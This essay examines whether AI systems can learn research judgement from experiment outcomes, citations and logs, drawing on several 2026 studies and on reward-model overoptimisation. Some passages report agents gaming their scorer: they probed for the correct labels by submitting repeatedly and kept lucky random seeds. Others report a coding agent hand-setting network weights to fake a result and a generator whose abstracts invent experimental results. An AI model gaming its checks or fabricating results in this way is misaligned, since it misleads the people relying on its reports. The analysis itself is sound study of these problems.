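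A measured result, such as which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark, doesn't depend on expert opinion. A model trained on such results can in principle outperform every expert at predicting them, because it isn't trained to match experts' forecasts. It still won't learn whether the benchmark mattered, and a good idea may score lower because somebody tested it badly.

Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past experiments, as Wen and colleagues did with published results. New outcomes are expensive to produce. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing and reviewing costs. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, could make 720,341 labels from existing citations.

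## Training on experiment logs and on research the AI runs itself

Paying people to carry out research ideas costs thousands of dollars per idea, so it will never supply many outcome labels. But laboratories run far more experiments than they publish, and AI systems can now run some experiments themselves. Both kinds of experiment could give a model the results of failed ideas as well as successful ones.

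### Predicting tens of thousands of experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed this kind of training in an online discussion of whether better taste would speed up AI research more than running more copies of a model. He thinks it may be somewhat tricky to give models very good taste, but not that hard. A developer could train a model by having it predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which would be impractical for a person. The developer would then use the model's predictions to estimate each experiment's value of information, and skip experiments whose results were already certain.

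Greenblatt sketches the idea in a few sentences and reports no test of it. In full, the loop would have five steps:

1. Propose. A researcher or a model describes an experiment, including conditions such as the amount of data and computing time. If conditions vary and the log omits them, the model can't tell whether an idea or its conditions produced a result.
2. Predict. The model gives a probability for each possible result. It needs complete logs to learn from, because a model that has seen only successes will expect every idea to succeed.
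3. Run. The laboratory runs the experiments whose results would most improve its decisions. They have to be cheap, or the model will get too few results.
4. Score. A program compares the prediction with the result, using a measure of success that people agreed on beforehand.
5. Update. The developer trains the model on the new results, failures included, and the loop starts again.

This loop needs accurate probabilities, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Take the researcher who gains 10 from adopting a method that works, loses 6 from one that doesn't, and pays 1 for a test. If the model gives a method a 95% chance of working, she should adopt it untested. But if such methods really work only 75% of the time, adopting untested is worth 6 on average and testing first is worth 6.5. The model could rank every pair of methods correctly and still lead her to skip tests she should run. A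 developer can discourage overconfidence with a penalty such as

penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the method works and 0 if it doesn't. For these methods, a model that answers 95% has an average penalty of about 0.23, while one that answers 75% has 0.19.

Skipping the "certain" experiments also creates selective labels, so the laboratory should run a few of them anyway. If it runs 50 chosen at random from those the model predicts with 98% confidence, about one prediction should be wrong. If ten are wrong, the model is overconfident.

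Logs also need to record why an experiment failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an idea that fails only because its training run becomes unstable. A researcher who reads the training log can correct the settings and may get a strong result, but a model that sees only the final score will learn that the idea was bad. They point out that people rarely publish such details, whereas AI agents record every failed attempt by default. They propose training future agents on these records but leave this to future work.

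### Rewarding a model for the results of its ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the loop without the prediction step. A language model proposes ideas, another program writes the code and runs the experiments, and the measured results become the rewards.

They used two problems. The first was to improve a method for teaching a small language model mathematics, scored by the share of test problems the model solved. The second was to reduce a small language model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, and it wrote 256 per round for the first problem and 128 for the second. An idea scored 0 if its code failed to run.

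Over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343. The best score in each round fluctuated but showed no clear upward trend. The average stayed below the 0.480 that the original method scored without any new idea.

Much of the rise may have come from more of the code running rather than from better ideas. If every idea that ran had scored 0.45, an increase in the share that ran from 56% to 76% would produce the same rise. The model's behaviour fits this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. On the second problem, the model proposed one of two simple changes in 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round and in 119 of 128 in the last.

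This loss of variety follows from rewarding each idea separately. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold one scores 0.70 one time in fifty and 0.40 the rest of the time. The bold idea averages 0.406, so training will favour the safe one. But a round of 128 different bold ideas has a 92% chance of including at least one that scores 0.70, if their results are independent. A laboratory that can test every idea and keep the best should therefore prefer the bold ones. Si, Yang and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

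They had more success when they used the results without retraining the model. In this method, called evolutionary search, a model reads earlier ideas with their scores, then combines the successful ones or tries something new. Within ten rounds, the best idea raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other problem, the best idea cut the time to reach a target error from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had already cut it to 2.1 minutes.

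The 69.4% is the highest of about 500 scores on one set of questions, so it probably includes some luck. The score also came from finding a simpler training formula early and then tuning its settings. But GPT-5, another model in the study, found better ideas on the second problem when it could read earlier results than when it produced the same number of ideas without them. A model can therefore learn from experiments within a project, but this doesn't make it better at choosing ideas for the next project.

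### A team of agents on one problem

The weak-to-strong problem, in which a weaker model (the teacher) labels the examples that train a stronger one, was harder. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The measure of success was

gap recovered = (trained model's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ideal score − teacher's score)

where the ideal score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ideal were 80%, a method scoring 70% would recover half the gap.

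Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which shared their findings and code, recovered 0.97 in a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the people were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest, or worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

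Tests on data the agents hadn't worked on provide better evidence. The best method also did well on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team applied a third method to a production model, Sonnet 4.0, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to depend on particular data and models.

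The agents also lost variety, although nobody was retraining them. They soon concentrated on a few approaches when left to choose their own. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction, the team improved faster and ended with a better score, so people supplied some of the judgment, or at least the variety, behind that result.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ask whether such research needs taste or just diversity if only the results matter. An agent-hour costs about $22, so a team can try many directions and keep those that score best. In earlier trials, having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective. Cheap experiments can make up for poor forecasts, but a researcher who can test only two of her ten ideas still has to forecast well.

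### Faraday and the Replica tasks

A measured score is easy to learn from, but much research doesn't have one. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a model as the judge instead. Their company, Inherent, built Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. Each task gives an agent a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour to reproduce the figure by running experiments on a seventh of a graphics processor. The original experiment is often too large for this, so the agent has to decide what to scale down while preserving what the experiment was meant to show.

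Inherent used reinforcement learning to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday directs OpenAI's Codex, a much larger coding agent that can write and run the code. A judge then reads the whole attempt and can rerun the code. It scores how well the attempt supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, whether it acted honestly, and how closely the figure matches the paper's.

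Faraday scored higher than both Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. The test result is the better guide to what Faraday learned, because the test tasks come from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. If the three systems were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. On average, though, Faraday's test scores were only 6% better than Opus 4.8's and 8% better than Codex's. Rewriting Codex's instructions over 24 rounds hardly narrowed the gap.

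Some attempts show what the training may have changed. In one task, the paper's neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm, but its training kept failing. The coding agent started setting the network's connections by hand, which would have produced the right figure without any learning. Faraday stopped the agent and found a way to train the network.

The strength of this evidence depends on the judge, which supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Falck and colleagues asked researchers to rank attempts, then measured how well their rankings agreed with the judge's and with each other's, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. The correlation between the judge and people was 0.19, which means, if there are no ties, that they ordered about 60% of pairs the same way. Between two people it was 0.30, or 65% of pairs. The comparison used tasks on which this judge disagreed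 most with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

In a second check, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, compared with the 14 or so expected by chance. But the judge had given Faraday a large advantage in all 41 cases, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday in general.

In *Import AI 469*, Clark presents Faraday as an early sign of scientific research taste. That is reasonable if taste means designing a faithful experiment on a small budget. But the question came from the original paper, and the answer had already proved worth publishing. Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday on 20 tasks with a new dataset or a new claim, and their judge preferred it to Codex on 19. They caution that they never compared the judge's preferences with people's on such tasks, and that another model wrote the new claims.

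### Choosing the next step in real sessions

Another way to test judgment is to use records of people's ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's next step was better.

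Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, and a judge who knows that one path was a detour may prefer almost any alternative. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20%.

The two sets can show what would happen in an ordinary mixture of moments. If a model won 64% of comparisons when the person went wrong and 20% when the person chose well, and if a share q of moments were of the first kind, it would win

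0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all comparisons. At q = 0.5, that is 42%. The model would win half only if people went wrong in about 68% of the moments. This is a rough calculation, since Anthropic doesn't give the 20% for Mythos Preview separately and many real decisions fall between the two kinds.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer Claude models are better at avoiding detours, or at least at suggesting steps that another Claude model rates favorably. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so some might have led to detours too. A model trained on such sessions would also be learning from selective labels, because the sessions record outcomes only for the steps that were taken.

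### When nobody supplies the score

The Princeton-led case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents a question but no measure of progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of how the agents went wrong. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and the agents handled all the engineering. But one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The other had to find a way to detect when a model's data has changed. It tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work.

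The agents treated weak tests as if they were strong ones. Suppose a direction has a 30% chance of working, and a small pilot experiment succeeds 40% of the time if the direction works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a failed pilot, the direction still has a 22% chance:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.22

If a working direction passed the pilot 90% of the time, a failed pilot would reduce the chance that the direction works to under 5%. An agent that can't tell these cases apart will abandon good ideas. In principle, Greenblatt's training could help, because a model that had predicted the results of thousands of pilots and their follow-ups could learn how strongly a failed pilot counts against a direction. The case studies tested general-purpose models without such training, so they don't refute his proposal.

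Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw most of the same failures. This agent managed its budget differently, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that their team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or simply became stuck. They also required the agents to submit something, which may have encouraged one agent to write up a negative result.

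An AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected every draft and raised many of the criticisms the human authors later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply rewards for training. But both final papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would accept a good one. A model couldn't learn from the reviewer's scores if every draft received the same one.

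Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar distinction after his own experiment. He told the podcast No Priors that he had tuned the training of a small language model by hand, using two decades of experience. He then gave an agent an objective, a metric and limits on what it could change, and left it running overnight. It found better settings that he had missed, partly because changing one setting alters the best value of others. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the gains to transfer smoothly to work that is harder to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the difference between the weak-to-strong agents, which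 had a score to improve, and the agents in the case studies, which didn't.

### Choosing the experiment and choosing the problem

In all of this work, including the case studies, people or published papers supplied the problem, and the systems chose ideas, experiments or next steps within it. Anthropic says its researchers are still better at choosing which problems matter, though it suspects that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Its own comparison can't settle this, because each session began with a problem somebody had already chosen.

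The same loop could in principle train a model to choose problems. The model would predict how useful work on each problem would be, the laboratory would pursue some of them, and the developer would score the predictions by an agreed measure, such as how many later projects used the results. But each label would require a whole project instead of one experiment. A laboratory that ran 10,000 experiments on 20 problems would have 10,000 results for training a model to choose experiments, but only 20 for training it to choose problems.

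## How many research outcomes an AI can learn from

The argument's third premise is that existing records contain, or laboratories can produce, enough research outcomes for a machine to learn taste from them. A researcher who finishes three projects a year for 40 years sees only 120 of her own ideas succeed or fail. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 6,000 pairs of ideas, and Tong and colleagues trained theirs on 720,341 pairs of papers. These are 50 times and about 6,000 times the researcher's total.

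In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from numbers like these that AI systems doing the work of AI researchers could quickly gather the equivalent of "millennia of experience". They could read every machine-learning paper, think at length about every experiment their laboratory had run, and learn from one another in parallel. A developer could also train them to predict the results of millions of experiments. His evidence that such experience improves judgment is an anecdote about an intern at a leading AI company who spent months suggesting experiments. A senior researcher kept replying that they didn't need to be run because he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner attributes this ability to the senior researcher's years of trying things out on models.

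The argument doesn't depend on models learning efficiently. If a model had to see 50 outcomes to learn what a person learns from one, 6,000 outcomes would still teach it as much as a person learns in a whole career.

However, people also learn from other people's results. A researcher who reads five papers a week for 40 years reads about 10,000, and a model's 6,000 pairs from published papers are more like this reading than like her 120 projects. But reading alone doesn't seem to make people good forecasters. The experts Wen and colleagues tested had published an average of 19 papers each and had presumably read many more, but they predicted results about as well as chance. The model's advantage may therefore come partly from how it uses outcomes. During training, it makes a prediction for every pair and then gets feedback, whereas few people guess a paper's results before looking at them.

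### What more data buys

Tong and colleagues report that their judge's accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training data:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of pairs)

Each tenfold increase in data then adds the same number of points, b. The larger Qwen3 model gained 13 points, from 69.7% to 82.7%. If the rise began at around 100 pairs, those 13 points cover nearly four tenfold increases, so b is about 3.4. Each further point would then require multiplying the data by 10^(1/3.4), or about 2. The next point after 82.7% would need another 720,000 pairs, and five more points would need about 23 million pairs in total. The smaller Qwen3 model gained 19 points, so each further point would take about 60% more data.

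On this curve, learning from 6,000 times as many outcomes as a human does in a career raises accuracy by only about 13 percentage points. The curve must also flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and luck affects how often people cite a paper.

Citation labels cost almost nothing, so doubling the data may be worthwhile, but new experiments cost more. If measured results followed the same curve, a developer with 6,000 outcomes would need 6,000 more to gain a point. Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid people $2,700 per idea to carry out ideas, and at that price the point would cost about $16 million. If AI agents could test an idea for $20, it would cost $120,000.

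A developer can also use a larger model. After training on the same pairs, Qwen2.5 scored 76.6% with 7 billion parameters and 81.5% with 32 billion.

The field the outcomes come from also matters. Tong and colleagues trained one set of models on 75,530 pairs from computer science alone, and another on those pairs plus about 645,000 from other fields. The extra data raised the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy on computer science papers only from 82.7% to 83.5%, a difference of about two test pairs. Across all eight models trained both ways, the average gain in computer science was 1.2 points, and two models got slightly worse. Outcomes from other fields may help most in a field that has few of its own, since training on computer science alone improved accuracy in physics and mathematics.

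### Outcomes that resemble each other

A count of outcomes exaggerates how much a model can learn if many of them are alike. Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey patients from a limited number of doctors' practices. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring a second one would add nothing. The standard correction is

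effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of outcomes, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group.

In research, a group might be all the pairs from one paper, which share the same authors, data and computing budget. Suppose 6,000 pairs come in groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth

6,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1,090

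independent outcomes. If someone extracted 100 pairs from each of the same 600 papers, the total would rise to 60,000, but the effective number would rise only to about 1,190. It could never exceed 1,200, or two per paper. Doubling the number of papers, by contrast, would double it. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives similar advice for trials that assign whole classes or hospital departments to a teaching method: the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

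Mule and colleagues' training set has this kind of overlap. Its 10,619 pairs come from at most 2,893 ideas, so the average idea appears in at least seven pairs. They formed the pairs within each benchmark's ranking. If idea A scored higher than B, and B scored higher than C, then the pair of A and C adds no new result. Ten ideas make 45 pairs from only ten scores. AlphaGo's value network overfitted on data with similar overlap, when it trained on many positions from each game.

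This objection has two good replies. The first is that the formula measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, while a model has to learn what makes one idea better than another. Outcomes from the same paper can be especially useful for learning this, because shared data and settings can't explain why one idea scored higher.

The second reply is that a person's projects also resemble each other. If the researcher's 120 projects fall into eight topics of 15 each, again with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same topic, they provide only as much information as 15 independent outcomes. The model's 1,090 are then about 70 times as many as hers, compared with 50 times before correcting for similarity. Similarity between outcomes reduces what both can learn, but it doesn't clearly favour the person.

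### Great successes are rare

Researchers most want to predict exceptional outcomes, but even a large dataset contains few of them. Suppose one kind of idea succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. After about 28 trials of each, the expected gap between their success rates is two standard errors, large enough to notice. Now suppose the first kind produces a breakthrough once in 500 attempts and the second once in 1,000. The first kind is again twice as likely to succeed, but it takes about 12,000 trials of each to see the difference equally clearly.

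A developer could make better use of the data by training a model to predict how large a success was, instead of whether it was a breakthrough. The model could then learn from modest successes too. This works if the features that make an idea slightly better than its rivals also make great successes more likely, but fails if breakthroughs come from kinds of ideas that usually do badly.

Aschenbrenner gives some reason for optimism about AI research. He notes that several of the field's biggest advances were simple changes, such as adding a layer's input back to its output or fixing a bug. The first Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, took only eight graphics processors a few days to train. An automated laboratory could try a very large number of such changes. He projected that, after four years of growth in computing power, a leading company could run 100,000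 experiments a year on GPT-4-level models, or tens of millions on models at the older GPT-3's level.

These figures also show that the same computers produce at least a hundred times as many small results as large ones. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI researchers could learn to predict whether a large experiment will succeed from a smaller version of it, or from the first 1% of its training. To learn from smaller versions, they would need cases where somebody had run both the small and the large experiment. The number of large experiments therefore limits how much they could learn about which changes that help small models also help large ones.

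### What a label leaves out

Each label on a pair of ideas is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so Wen and colleagues' 6,000 labels contain at most 6,000 bits of information, enough to store 750 characters of plain text. The descriptions of the ideas contain far more information, but a model can read those without any labels.

A researcher learns much more from a failed project than the fact that it failed. She may find that half the improvement vanished when she repeated the experiment, or that the test questions contained duplicates. Each discovery may help her choose her next project, but papers leave out most of them.

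A label records which of two ideas did better but not why, so Mule and colleagues looked for papers that compared two ideas and explained the result. They collected explanations for 170 training pairs. The search covered only pairs whose results came from the same paper, so it doesn't measure how often papers give reasons. They also had GPT-5 write explanations without seeing the results, and kept 1,369 in which it had picked the right winner. Training on the explanations from papers, written by people who had seen the results, gave an accuracy of 37.5%. Training on GPT-5's explanations gave 25.5%, hardly better than before training, although there were eight times as many of them. After reinforcement learning, the remaining gap between the two models was small enough to be chance. The explanations from papers were therefore at least as useful as the much larger set from GPT-5.

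Complete experiment logs would include more of what papers omit. A model could predict every measurement in a log, not just the final result, so even a failed project would provide hundreds of predictions to check. But a log contains only what was recorded. If a researcher dropped an approach because of a conversation over lunch, the log shows only that the experiments stopped. A project's log also gives only one outcome for the decision to start that project, however many measurements it contains.

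Sharing experience among copies of a model solves a different problem. It saves each copy from having to repeat what another has learned, but the copies still have to run experiments to produce new outcomes, and Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important limit on automated research. Copies may also choose similar experiments. If 1,000 copies each run one experiment and every two results have a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives

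1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent outcomes. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's essays, raises a related doubt, that 100 million AI researchers might lose much of their advantage to duplicated work and the cost of communicating. A developer can reduce duplication by giving the copies different directions, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did with their nine agents.

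### Which choices have enough outcomes

How much a machine can learn therefore depends on the kind of choice it has to make. The table compares the data one person gathers in a career with the data a machine might have. It assumes that a small experiment takes a working day, a project four months and a research programme ten years.

| Choice | Outcomes in a 40-year career | Outcomes a machine might learn from |
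|---|---|---|
| Which small AI experiment to run | About 10,000 | Tens of millions a year, on Aschenbrenner's projection |
| Which project to start | 120 | Thousands of measured results, or hundreds of thousands of citation comparisons |
| Which research programme to pursue | 4 | Perhaps 2,000 from the historical record |

Small experiments are plentiful, and a laboratory can run more of them wherever its model predicts badly. For projects, the number of outcomes available depends on the kind of label used. Citation comparisons are abundant, but measured results are much scarcer, and most come from the few fields that test competing methods on shared benchmarks.

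The figure of 2,000 programmes is only an illustration. If they came from 50 fields with 40 programmes each, and outcomes within a field had a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much information as 160 independent outcomes. That is far more than any person sees. But by Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases for each measure, it would be enough to fit a formula with eight to ten measures at most. Faster computers would add little to this record in fields where researchers have to wait for patients to recover or crops to grow.

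## When what pays off changes

The argument's last premise is that what a model learns from past outcomes stays valid as fields change. This can fail in three ways. A field may change so that the features that once marked a good idea no longer do. The easy discoveries of a certain kind may run out, so that ideas resembling past successes now mostly fail. Or researchers may follow the model's advice, which changes what they work on and therefore the results the model learns from next.

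### How fast taste loses value

Sourbut treats taste as a stock that researchers build up from experience and gradually lose. People lose some of it because they age or get distracted, which doesn't apply to a machine. Taste also loses value because each discovery moves research a little further from the conditions in which researchers formed their intuitions. Reading every textbook and expert interview would therefore give a machine only a one-time boost. Sourbut expects the loss to be slow in steady fields and very rapid in AI, but he offers no measurements.

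Learning taste from feedback is a problem when results arrive more slowly than the field changes. If an outcome takes five years to observe and the field changes every two, the label is out of date before anyone can train on it. Fast progress alone isn't a problem, because results can arrive faster too. If a laboratory did ten years of research in one year, its taste would go out of date ten times as fast, but it would also have ten years of results to update it with.

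The best evidence of stability comes from citations. Tong and colleagues trained judges on papers published through 2024, and their best one, a Qwen3 model, did about as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones. A smaller Qwen3 judge improved from 77.3% to 80.9%. But four of the five judges built on the older Qwen2.5 models lost about 7 or 8 points. The table compares the largest of these with the best Qwen3 judge.

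| Field | Qwen2.5 judge, papers through 2024 | Qwen2.5 judge, 2025 papers | Qwen3 judge, papers through 2024 | Qwen3 judge, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 82.7% | 70.7% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Physics | 79.4% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics | 86.8% | 73.1% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Other fields | 78.4% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| All | 81.5% | 73.9% | 82.7% | 83.1% |

Both judges learned from the same citation labels, so the age of the labels can't explain why only one of them got worse. A likelier reason is that Qwen3's training data probably included more about the topics of 2025, since this version came out in July 2025 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024. That data may also have included some of the test papers, but Qwen3 still scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December, after its release. Old labels may therefore stay useful if the model trained on them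 is recent.

The comparison also partly supports Sourbut's view that taste ages faster in fast-moving fields. Relative to the newer judge, the older one lost about 14 points in computer science and 4 in physics. But it also lost about 10 in mathematics, which one would expect to change slowly. The mathematics figure rests on only 104 pairs from 2025.

This is a mild test of the premise. Tong and colleagues counted citations on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between 7 and 19 months old. Most of the people citing papers in 2026 were probably already doing research in 2024, and a fashionable topic often stays fashionable for more than a year. A judge can therefore do well by recognising what researchers currently want to read. The test can't show whether the papers the judge prefers will still matter in 2035, or whether the judge could recognise the start of a new field. The two papers in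 each pair also had very different citation counts, so a slightly worse judge might give mostly the same answers.

Taste does seem to fade over longer periods. When Gong and colleagues trained their model of journal decisions on those from 2015 to 2020 instead of recent ones, its advantage over guessing was only about two-thirds as large.

### When the easy ideas run out

Suppose there are 40 possible ideas of a certain kind, and 20 of them would work. Researchers choose sensibly and try 25, of which 15 work. A model trained on the record will learn that such ideas succeed 60% of the time. But only 5 of the remaining 15 ideas would work, or 33%, so the model's forecast for the next idea is far too high even though it learned the record correctly.

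If every kind of idea became less productive at the same rate, the model could still rank ideas correctly, but it would misjudge which ones are safe to adopt untested and when to stop. In practice, researchers probably work hardest on the kinds that have succeeded most, so those decline first and the ranking changes too. A new instrument or a larger computer can also make a seemingly exhausted kind of idea productive again, and a model trained on data from the unproductive period would then underestimate it.

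Similarly, economists have argued that productivity across research as a whole has been falling for decades because ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues and by Jones for this view. If they are right, a model that bases its predictions on what past projects achieved will tend to overestimate what similar new projects will achieve.

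### Forecasts that change their own results

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A research laboratory could do the same with ideas. Suppose it works on two kinds, A and B, which would succeed 55% and 45% of the time if they had equal support. The laboratory gives more staff to whichever kind its model favours. For each percentage point that the forecast is above or below 50%, the real success rate moves half a point in the same direction. The model starts with a forecast of 55% for A. After the laboratory acts on it, A succeeds 57.5% of the time. The laboratory retrains the model on the new results, so the forecast becomes 57.5% and the success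 rate rises to 58.75%. Further rounds bring both numbers to 60%, where they stay:

55% + 0.5 × (60% − 50%) = 60%

Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. Let D(θ) be the cases and results that occur when people act on model θ. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

In other words, no other model would better fit the results that θ* itself brings about, so retraining returns the same model.

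At the stable point, the laboratory's model gives A 60% and B 40%, and both forecasts are exactly right. Yet half of the 20-point gap exists only because A gets more staff. To discover this, the laboratory would have to give some B ideas the same support as A ideas, because comparing forecasts with results wouldn't reveal it.

Rewarding the model for accuracy could make matters worse. The stable model's squared-error penalty averages 0.24. Suppose another model forecasts 100% for A and 0% for B, and the laboratory then shifts so much staff that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. This model's forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, but its average penalty is only 0.20 because its exaggeration makes the results more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the one with the lowest error on the results it causes, and show that the two can differ.

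Retraining reaches a stable point in this example because a one-point change in the forecast changes the results by less than one point. If the results changed by more than that, the forecasts would move further apart with each retraining, until the laboratory stopped supporting B. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when results respond weakly enough and the error measure has a suitable shape, and that otherwise it may not. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points end at the model with the highest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes, even though the forecasts shape the data, and asks whether such forecasts are valuable.

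A forecast can also make itself wrong. If fifty laboratories all pursue the idea that a judge rates highest, 49 will find that somebody else has published first. The judge's next version, trained on those results, will rate that kind of idea lower. If the crowding is severe enough, the judge may rate one kind of idea highest one year and another the next, although neither kind has changed.

### Why the top-rated idea disappoints

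Even if a field doesn't change, the ideas a judge rates highest would tend to be worse than their ratings suggest. Suppose 100 ideas are equally good, and the judge's rating of each contains an independent error that follows a bell curve. On average, the highest rating is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, compared with about 1.5 for 10 ideas and 3.2 for 1,000. This happens even though the judge is unbiased, with errors that average zero over all the ideas, because choosing the top-rated idea means choosing the one with the largest error in its favour.

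Real ideas differ in quality, so the top-rated idea is usually better than average, and the researcher should still choose it. But if true quality varies as much as the judge's errors do, she should expect only about half of the idea's apparent lead over the average to be real.

The problem gets worse when some ratings are less reliable than others. If the judge rates 50 familiar ideas and 50 strange ones, all equally good, and its errors are twice as large for the strange ones, the top-rated idea will almost always be a strange one. A program that searches through thousands of ideas for the highest rating therefore tends to pick the kind its judge rates least accurately. An upper-confidence rule also favours uncertain options, but it then tests them and corrects the estimate, which a search that relies only on ratings does not do.

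### Learning to please the judge

Training a generator on a judge's ratings is a more powerful kind of search, because the generator can learn which features produce high ratings and add them to every idea. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model's ratings as the true scores. They trained other reward models on those ratings, then optimised a language model to score highly on these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

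When they simply picked the highest-rated of many answers, the change in the true score followed a curve of the form

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors take over. The true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone, although the judge reports its highest scores yet. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall.

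To draw this curve for research, someone would have to carry out ideas from several stages of a generator's training and see when the real results stop improving. Tong and colleagues leave experimental tests of their generator's ideas to future work. They compared its ideas with those of three leading language models, and the same three models voted on the winners. The generator's average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. The voters had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that accuracy may not carry over to a generator trained to win comparisons, which can produce abstracts unlike those of any real paper.

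One of Tong and colleagues' examples illustrates the risk. The trained generator proposed a way to make language models explore more varied solutions, and its abstract reports success in mathematics, coding and science, though nobody had run an experiment. The untrained model's abstract also invents results, so training didn't introduce the problem, but it didn't remove it either. One voter explained its preference for the trained model's idea by calling the idea more elegant and "better-branded". Such qualities may well attract citations, but they don't help the method work.

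### Whether AI narrows what science studies

If researchers relied on similar models, they might all crowd into the same topics. In the largest relevant study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences apply AI methods. They used another model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how much of that space random batches of papers spanned.

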